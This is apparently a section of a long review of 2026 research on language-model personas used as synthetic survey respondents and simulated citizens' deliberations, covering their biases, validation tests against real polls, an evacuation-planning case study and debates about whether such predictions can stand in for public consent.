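In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this exaggeration in four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries for the latter. Among real American respondents, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, they explained up to 67 per cent. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as the small model's. When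 Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group a campaign or product should target, they chose the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

Simulated people are also too consistent across issues. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated people's answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Most real people do not follow a party line on everything, especially if they take little interest in politics. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, exaggerated the correlation most, although the researchers tested it on only one survey.

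Morris and colleagues found that their simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and their simulated Democrats not liberal enough, the opposite of what Bang and colleagues found. The form of the answers may explain part of the difference. If a model gives each Republican a 75 per cent chance of approving of a policy, averaging the probabilities gives 75 per cent approval, but recording only the most likely answer gives 100 per cent. The form of the answers can't fully explain the difference, because two of the models that Bang and colleagues tested also gave probabilities and still exaggerated the gap between the parties. The prompt used by Morris and colleagues also told the model to expect many "don't know" answers on obscure policies, which would pull the parties together.

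### Predicting individuals

An accuracy of 60 per cent for individuals is hard to judge without a simpler method for comparison. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the models at best equalled the table. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

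The table has an important advantage, though, because it is built from real people's answers to the very question researchers want to predict. The comparison shows that a language model is a poor substitute for existing survey data, but no such table can be built for a question nobody has asked.

Giving a model a respondent's personal details does not necessarily make its answers more accurate. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, put 31 questions from the World Values Survey to two models, with and without a description of an American respondent that covered eight characteristics, such as age, income and religion. The description brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers less accurate, especially on a few questions and for underrepresented groups. Both models were small,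 and one, Llama 2, dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about the best current models. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models of many sizes against a large American election survey. They also found weak results for subgroups, as well as severe sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

### Why more personas do not help

A survey of randomly chosen people becomes more accurate as it grows because chance differences between samples average out. A silicon sample also has chance differences, but most of its error is bias, which every persona shares. If the true share is *p*, the personas' answers settle at *p* + *b*, and there are *n* personas, the expected squared error is

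*b*² + (*p* + *b*)(1 − *p* − *b*)/*n*

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose half the public supports a measure, but the share of a model's personas supporting it settles at 60 per cent, a bias of 10 points. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Sample size | Random sample of people | Biased silicon sample |
|---|---|---|
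| 25 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 10.0 |

A million personas are therefore no more accurate than 25 randomly chosen people who all answer. They are also more misleading, because the usual formula gives a million answers a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. The effective sample size of a group of agents has a similar limit, for the same reason.

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining a GPT model with a Claude model also left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two models shared much of their bias.

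Real surveys have biases too. According to Morris and colleagues, only 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans answer a pollster's calls and texts, and those who do may differ from the rest. A fair test therefore compares both simulated answers and survey results with an outcome that neither can influence, such as an election.

### Predictions made in advance

Verasight used GPT-6-sol and 1,000 personas per state to forecast 14 races five weeks before the 2026 Senate elections, so the model could not have seen the results in training. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day. The personas' forecasts had the right winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polling averages did in 10. With so few races, this is only modest evidence that the polls were better, but the personas were clearly not more accurate.

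Results were more encouraging when researchers didn't need exact percentages. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which draft questions were worth including in a survey. They created simulated twins of 1,271 people in and around Baltimore, using their profiles and their answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 new questions for each twin. The researchers registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had asked the public these questions.

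The measure of success was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the questions in exactly the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance.

| Order of the 22 questions by | Simulated respondents | One half of the real sample predicting the other |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
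| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Two statistical methods based on the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer, so the language model provided useful information on new questions that these simpler methods lacked. Some predictions were still far off. For example, the twins' average answer was that they walked a few times a week, while the real residents' was only a few times in the past month.

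### Better personas and human corrections

Bafna and colleagues summarise several other successes of silicon samples. Models have predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments, such as whether one message persuades more people than another, but they overestimated the effects' absolute size. An experiment compares two groups, so a bias that raises both groups' scores by 10 points cancels out. Park and colleagues (2024) built personas from long interviews with 1,052 people. The personas predicted these people's survey answers almost as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

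Fine-tuning a model on survey data can also help. In the Baltimore test, it raised the rank correlation for the spread of answers from 0.31 to 0.44. Like interviews, it needs data from real people, and Morris and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose for new events, because researchers would have to run a survey first.

Another approach is to give personas more varied opinions. Making the model's answers more random adds variety, but real people usually give the same answer when asked again. Bang and colleagues found that this and similar remedies reduced the consistency of one model's answers over ten days to between 33 and 59 per cent of the human level. They instead gave each persona a lasting level of interest in politics, a set of values and some disagreements with its own party. Personas that followed politics less had more disagreements. They then adjusted the answers to match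 real totals for the whole population and for each party. Among methods with nearly human consistency, theirs best reproduced the links between opinions in all six combinations of model and survey, but its errors were still larger than the differences between two groups of real people.

Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Suppose 60 per cent of a very large silicon sample approve of a proposal. Researchers survey 500 of the people the twins are modelled on and find that approval is 6 points lower among them than among their own twins. They subtract 6 from 60 and report 54 per cent.

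This saves money only if the twins match individuals closely. If they give the same answer as their human counterparts 90 per cent of the time, the corrected figure is about as precise as a survey of 1,300 people. At 70 per cent, that falls to about 420 people, and the researchers would have done better to ignore the twins. Giving the twins less weight avoids this loss of precision but adds little.

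### Questions about AI

Some of these tests included questions about AI and its effects, and the results were poor. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) describes the centre's first survey of Americans about data centres, in January 2026. About a quarter had heard a lot about them and another quarter nothing at all. Among the twins, both figures were 3 per cent, and the remaining 94 per cent had heard "a little". Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that by September more people considered data centres bad for the environment and energy costs. In Morris and Leff's study, a question about whether workers with AI skills are less likely to lose their jobs had an average error of 29 points, one of the largest among the 52 questions.

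These questions concern AI in general, and reactions to a particular action by an AI system are probably harder to predict. For example, an assistant might be able to cancel a subscription its user seems to have forgotten. Pollsters have probably never asked about this, party loyalty does little to predict people's views, and those views may depend on details such as the price or whether the assistant could have asked first. Giving the model recent news does not reliably help either. When Morris and colleagues tried it, most answers got worse because all the personas moved towards the national opinion that the news implied.

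An AI system choosing between actions mainly needs to predict which one people would prefer, so the Baltimore result is more relevant here than the average errors. With a rank correlation of 0.71, the model would put about three out of four pairs of questions in the right order. But those questions covered subjects as different as walking and local businesses, and the twins had 258 earlier answers to draw on. Two ways of handling the same subscription would probably be much closer in popularity and so harder to rank.

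The loss of extreme answers matters even more for this use. In the United States, 11 per cent of people would ban all abortions. If the same share of people would object strongly to an action, a silicon sample might contain no strong objectors. Developers could avoid this by asking real people about the kinds of decisions that come up often. With a random sample of 400 people, the estimated approval rate for an action would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true figure, and in this example about 44 of the people would be strong objectors.

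## Simulated deliberation compared with a real one

Silicon samples are meant to reproduce the opinions people already have, while a simulated mini-public also has to show how deliberation would change them. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced materials. The participants talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), it is not unusual for average opinions to shift substantially between the two surveys.

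In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for simulating a deliberation. The agents' opinions should vary across demographic groups as they do in the real population (representation), and what one agent says should affect what the others conclude (interaction). A simulation that meets only the first condition is effectively a survey, because the discussion doesn't change the agents' conclusions. If it meets only the second, the agents do respond to each other's arguments, but their opinions don't reflect those of the real population.

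### 640 Korean personas

To test representation, the researchers took 640 fictional Koreans, each with a short life story, from an existing collection of personas. They included equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. They asked the personas eight policy questions from two national surveys, reducing each question to two options. One question was whether the government should help working parents by promoting flexible work or by raising the cap on parental-leave pay. The main model was GPT-6-sol, and the researchers repeated the test with five others.

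The personas' answers differed from the real survey by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Nearly all the personas chose flexible work, for example, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. The average error by question was 31 points. The real public was fairly evenly divided on most questions, so predicting 50 per cent for every question would have been off by only about 9 points.

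The personas were no better at showing which groups were more supportive. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups, such as people over 60 and people in their twenties. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Many of the real differences were tiny, but among the 39 that exceeded five points, the personas matched the direction of only 14 and reversed 19.

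The model's average error fell from 41 points without a persona to 30 with a persona's sex, age, education and region. With a life story added, the error was 31. The other models were off by 23 to 31 points. The personas chose between two options, while real respondents had ranked up to nine, but giving the personas the original questionnaire didn't reduce the error. Pew Research Center's American twins came much closer to real people's responses, perhaps partly because their profiles included many of each person's earlier answers.

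### Debates in which nobody listens

Each debate had six personas, three from each side of a question. Each agent read the full transcript and spoke once in each of three rounds. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers asked each agent privately which option it preferred and kept the answers out of the transcript.

Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides, depending on the question. To test whether the other agents had caused this, Jang and colleagues ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, in which each agent still spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. The table shows the percentage of agents choosing the first option, with GPT-6-sol as the model. Every room started at 50 per cent. The eighth question is missing because too few personas chose its second option to fill the rooms.

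| First option, and the alternative | Real survey | All personas, before debate | Model without a persona | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the environment before growth, or the reverse | 68 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Stronger penalties for environmental harm, or voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 18 | 42 | 33 |
| Adapt to climate change first, or change energy sources first | 70 | 97 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
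| Develop renewable energy, or recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 100 | 25 | 24 |
| Expand childcare, or improve teaching | 58 | 79 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax benefits for families, or cash | 56 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier housing loans, or reserved homes for families | 53 | 98 | 49 | 95 | 93 |

The last two columns are almost the same except on penalties. For five of the six models, debates and monologues differed by less than half an agent per room on average. The difference was slightly larger for Qwen-3.8-flash.

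Equal averages could hide an effect if agents persuaded one another in opposite directions in different rooms. To check, the researchers ran the monologues twice. The difference between a debate and a monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two monologues. So the other agents had some influence, mostly on the question about penalties, but much less than one might infer from the number of changed minds. Asking the private question again, without any speeches, changed 16 per cent of answers and left the rooms close to an even split. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from agents reading their own speeches.

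None of this is visible in the transcripts. Two language models classified 70 per cent of turns in the first round and 94 per cent in the third as responding to a specific earlier point. But rooms in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well on this measure, on respect and on the quality of reasons, so high scores are not evidence that agents persuaded one another.

### Why restating a position stops most movement

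In another version of the debate, the prompt for an agent's first speech included one extra line stating which side the agent supported. With GPT-6-sol, the share of agents changing sides fell from 48 per cent to zero. With the other models, it fell from 40–49 per cent to 1–15 per cent.

Without that line, an agent's history doesn't include its first private answer. The agent has only a persona and a question, and it may argue for either side in its first speech. It then reads this speech whenever the researchers ask for its opinion, and tends to agree with it. With the line, the agent argues for the stated side from the start, and reading its own speeches keeps it on that side. It is therefore misleading to say that an agent without the line changes its mind, because it had no record of an earlier opinion.

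Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the transcript before the private question. In one set of debates, agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched. Hiding a like-minded agent's speeches made no difference, but when the researchers hid the agent's own speeches, 47 per cent switched. The effect was weaker for GPT-6-sol in a larger repeat, where 14 to 26 per cent switched. The researchers can't tell whether the agents persuade themselves, try to be consistent or treat the extra line as an instruction.

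Depending on one sentence in the prompt, either about half the agents change sides or hardly any do. Nothing in the simulation indicates which result is closer to how people behave.

### Drift towards the model's view

In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that simulated partisan debaters drift towards the view of the underlying model, whatever their persona. The Korean debates showed a similar drift. On six of the seven questions, groups ended with nearly the same opinions whether the six agents all started on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. With GPT-6-luna, for instance, groups that began by unanimously preferring better teaching ended up unanimously preferring more childcare.

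However, the model's view can depend on whether it has a persona. On the two questions about climate strategy and technology, GPT-6-sol without a persona nearly always chose the option that its debates rejected. The debates ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. A developer who wants to predict where a simulation will drift therefore has to test the model with the personas it will use, because its answers without them can suggest the wrong direction.

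Some researchers are trying to make simulated discussions more realistic. In most simulations, an agent processes the conversation only when its turn comes, whereas people at a town hall meeting listen, react and often decide to stay quiet. In *Think-Before-Speak*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) have every agent update a private record after each speech of how far the discussion conflicts with its views, how isolated it would be if it spoke, and whether it is seeking a turn to speak. If several agents are, the software chooses the one with the shortest estimated response time.

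In simulated town hall meetings about a climate policy, agents were more willing to speak when they privately recorded a conflict with their views, and less willing when they recorded pressure to stay silent. These categories come from psychological theories that predict this result, so the agents may have been completing the pattern in the form they had to fill in. The private records make a simulation easier to inspect, but they do not show that a real meeting would go the same way. Hiding the other speakers from the agents would be a useful test for this simulation too.

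### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. After studying the issue and meeting for three days, the citizens' panel recommended resuming. The organisers had released individual records from the first survey, which let Jang and colleagues build 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. They picked the records so that, as a group, they matched the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion.

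The agents gave an opinion, read a short summary of each side's case, gave an opinion again and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
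| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Only Claude Haiku 5.5 started with views close enough to the real panel's for chance to explain the difference. After reading the summaries, five of the six models became less favourable to resuming construction, while the panel became slightly more favourable. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation.

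During the real discussion, the panel's percentage barely moved. The simulated debates shifted the percentage by 18 points for two models, but by only two to three points for GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5. This is weak evidence that those three simulate deliberation well, because agents that ignored the debate would also have matched the panel's lack of change. A poll in which discussion changed many people's views would be a better test.

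The steady percentage also leaves out a large change in the real panel. The share of undecided members fell from 35.8 per cent at the start to 3.3 per cent at the end, so support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel. When the agents could also reserve judgement, the share of undecided agents before the debate ranged from 11 per cent in one model to 67 per cent in another.

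The agents did better at identifying which groups were more in favour. They were right in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons, depending on the model, but the percentages within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. These profiles included the person's party, which the 640 personas lacked. Including party also helped the American simulations in the previous section.

A further experiment helps explain why discussion had so little effect. Each agent read an argument against its current position, presented in one of four ways. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93 per cent of the time when the argument appeared as their own previous turn, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, arguments were less persuasive when attributed to another participant than when unlabelled.

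The models' knowledge of the real poll's result evidently didn't make the test too easy. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than two points closer to the panel. Telling agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the results closer, but mostly because the agents stayed on the side they were given.

Unlike the real event, the simulated one had no experts, moderators or questions. The researchers also wrote the summaries themselves, so their wording may partly explain the shift towards halting. These differences don't explain the wrong starting opinions, because the agents gave those before reading anything. The researchers ran the agents with step-by-step reasoning switched off and did not test the strongest models available. In Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment, only the strongest model made good use of what other agents knew, so better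 models might also make better use of other agents' arguments in a debate. The results also don't rule out Leike's proposal to train a model on records of real deliberations.

### Using simulations to find objections

Jang and colleagues think simulated debates are more promising as a way to collect arguments. Their agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in the first round and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. The simulation doesn't need to get the percentages right for this use, because people can check an argument without knowing how many real residents would raise it. For example, if a persona points out that a new bus timetable would strand night-shift nurses, planners can check the timetable.

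Agents may not need to influence one another to produce useful reasons. In rooms where agents stuck to a stated position, they gave about as many reasons as agents in the other rooms, and more of the agents covered both sides. For collecting reasons, assigning positions may work better than waiting to see which agents change sides.

A list of objections can still be incomplete. The Korean surveys recorded opinions, not arguments, so the researchers couldn't check whether the agents had found the reasons that real people give. A comparison between a simulated debate and the transcript of a real assembly on the same question could test this. If the assembly raised 40 distinct objections and the simulation found 30 of them, the missing ten would matter most, especially if they all came from one group. Until researchers have made such comparisons, the objections a simulation produces are worth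 investigating, but if it produces none, that is no reason to be confident that the public has none.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a practical case with a similar aim. The researchers worked with a university's emergency preparedness team for 16 months. The agents simulated a crowd rather than deliberating about policy, and the team used the simulation to look for problems in its plans.

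The first version had 100 agents react online to a lockdown announcement. The team thought the subject was important but distrusted the results because it could not compare them with real conversations. It switched to the annual graduation ceremony, which it could observe. A version with 3,000 agents showed crowds forming well short of the exits, as students heading for distant exits collided on the way. The team used recordings of this simulation to train volunteers.

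The researchers then watched the real ceremony in May 2025 and found that more than half of those attending were family and friends, whom they had left out of the simulation. The worst congestion arose where students went to meet them. The final version had nearly 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1 produced the agents' decisions and messages, while ordinary software moved them around the stadium.

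This version led to proposals to open an unused exit in the north-west corner, to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. With the exit open in severe weather, 80 per cent of the simulated crowd left in 23 per cent less time. Moving the volunteers, which the team had initially favoured, made little difference. The team adopted the training and the separate procedures, and began a formal review of the exit.

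The adoption shows that officials found the simulation useful, but no real evacuation has tested its forecasts. The researchers discovered the role of families by watching real people, and the simulation helped most where the team could correct it.

### Would an accurate simulation carry authority?

Even if a simulation could predict exactly what a citizens' assembly would recommend, its prediction would not count as public approval. If a city's AI system proposed closing a library and predicted that an assembly would approve, the public would not yet have approved the closure. Similarly, a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office, and people would still insist on voting.

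In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) give two reasons for this kind of resistance. First, some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and not only for the decisions they produce. A resident who speaks against closing the library takes part in governing the city, even if everyone could have predicted the speech. Second, people with unequal power and deep moral disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences. Someone who loses a vote can accept the result because they had the same say as everyone else, but a simulation gives them no say. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but see a role for them in the wider public debate, such as helping people find information and hold leaders to account.

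Most South Koreans had no part in the Shin-Kori discussions, so a defender of simulations could answer that mini-publics already speak for people who were not there. But the panel's members were citizens who would live with the result. They could question the experts, object to the materials or refuse to take part, and other citizens could ask them to explain their choice. An accurate simulation reproduces the recommendation without any of this. The objection is therefore strongest for decisions that people expect to share in making, and weaker for minor ones that officials already make without consulting anyone.

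Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, defend a more limited use. They distinguish using predictions as a source of knowledge from using them as part of the decision procedure. A policymaker could use predictions to screen proposals for likely worries and objections, or to check a belief that the public would accept a policy. The city could learn from a simulation that parents would object to losing the library's homework club, change the plan, and then hold its usual consultation so that people still have their say.

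This answers much, but not all, of Lazar and Manuali's objection. Lim and Savulescu also suggest that predictions could help policymakers justify their proposals. That use comes closer to claiming public support, and the errors in the Korean tests make it hard to defend at present. There is also a practical danger that an official with a cheap and confident forecast may decide the consultation is no longer worth the money.

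The same distinction applies to an AI assistant acting for one person. A prediction that the user would agree can help the assistant decide what to propose, but it is not consent. When there is no time to ask, the assistant may have to rely on the prediction, but its authority to act then has to come from rules the user accepted beforehand, not from the prediction's accuracy.

### Conditions for use

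Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, worry about accurate simulations as well as bad ones. A model of a crowd at a large event could help planners improve an evacuation, but it could also help an attacker do the most harm. A model of how immigrants respond to policies could improve public services or make deportations more effective. They propose three preconditions:

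1. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. Developers should check such simulations against what members of the group report about their own lives, because historical data may reflect past discrimination.
2. The people whom a simulation represents should help to design it, including the choice of scenarios and outcomes. They should also receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest them.
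3. Someone has to be accountable. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, and the party that commissioned it should not control its validation.

The second condition is hard to meet. Li, Das and Shirado's project probably would not meet it, because they worked mainly with five university officials, although students and families had good reason to want a safer evacuation. Meeting it would also remove much of the saving in time and money that makes simulations attractive. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a minute could not involve people in each simulation, but people could help design the system as a whole and decide which kinds of decisions it may base on simulations. Habermolt's option to correct an agent also gives people some control, though few users have used it.

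### Simulated support presented as real

Simulated opinions have already been misused. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The article did not at first mention that the figure came from Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI (New Statesman, 2026). Axios later described Aaru in an editor's note as "an AI simulation research firm" (Tangermann, *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*).

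Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), published the same month, shows how easily such a mistake can happen. It reports 75.7 per cent support for expanding Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, to cover more care after birth, and 79.2 per cent support for paid maternity leave from employers. It explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals, but it calls the result a poll and gives the figures to a tenth of a percentage point, as if they were counts of real answers. Anyone who quotes only the percentages presents simulated answers as real public support.

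Labels would prevent that mistake, but not selective reporting. In the Shin-Kori test, a supporter of the reactors could have published Qwen-3.8-flash's first result, 89 per cent for resuming, and an opponent could have published DeepSeek-V4.1's result after the debate, 31 per cent. Both would have been accurately labelled as simulations of the same public. A company that wanted to show support for its AI system's actions could choose the model, the prompt and the stage of the discussion in the same way. Registering these choices before the first run would limit selective reporting, as would the independent validation that Luo and colleagues ask for.

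FiftyPlusOne, which combines polls into averages and election forecasts, does not accept simulated polls. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* explains that the site counts a source as a poll only if it interviews real people.
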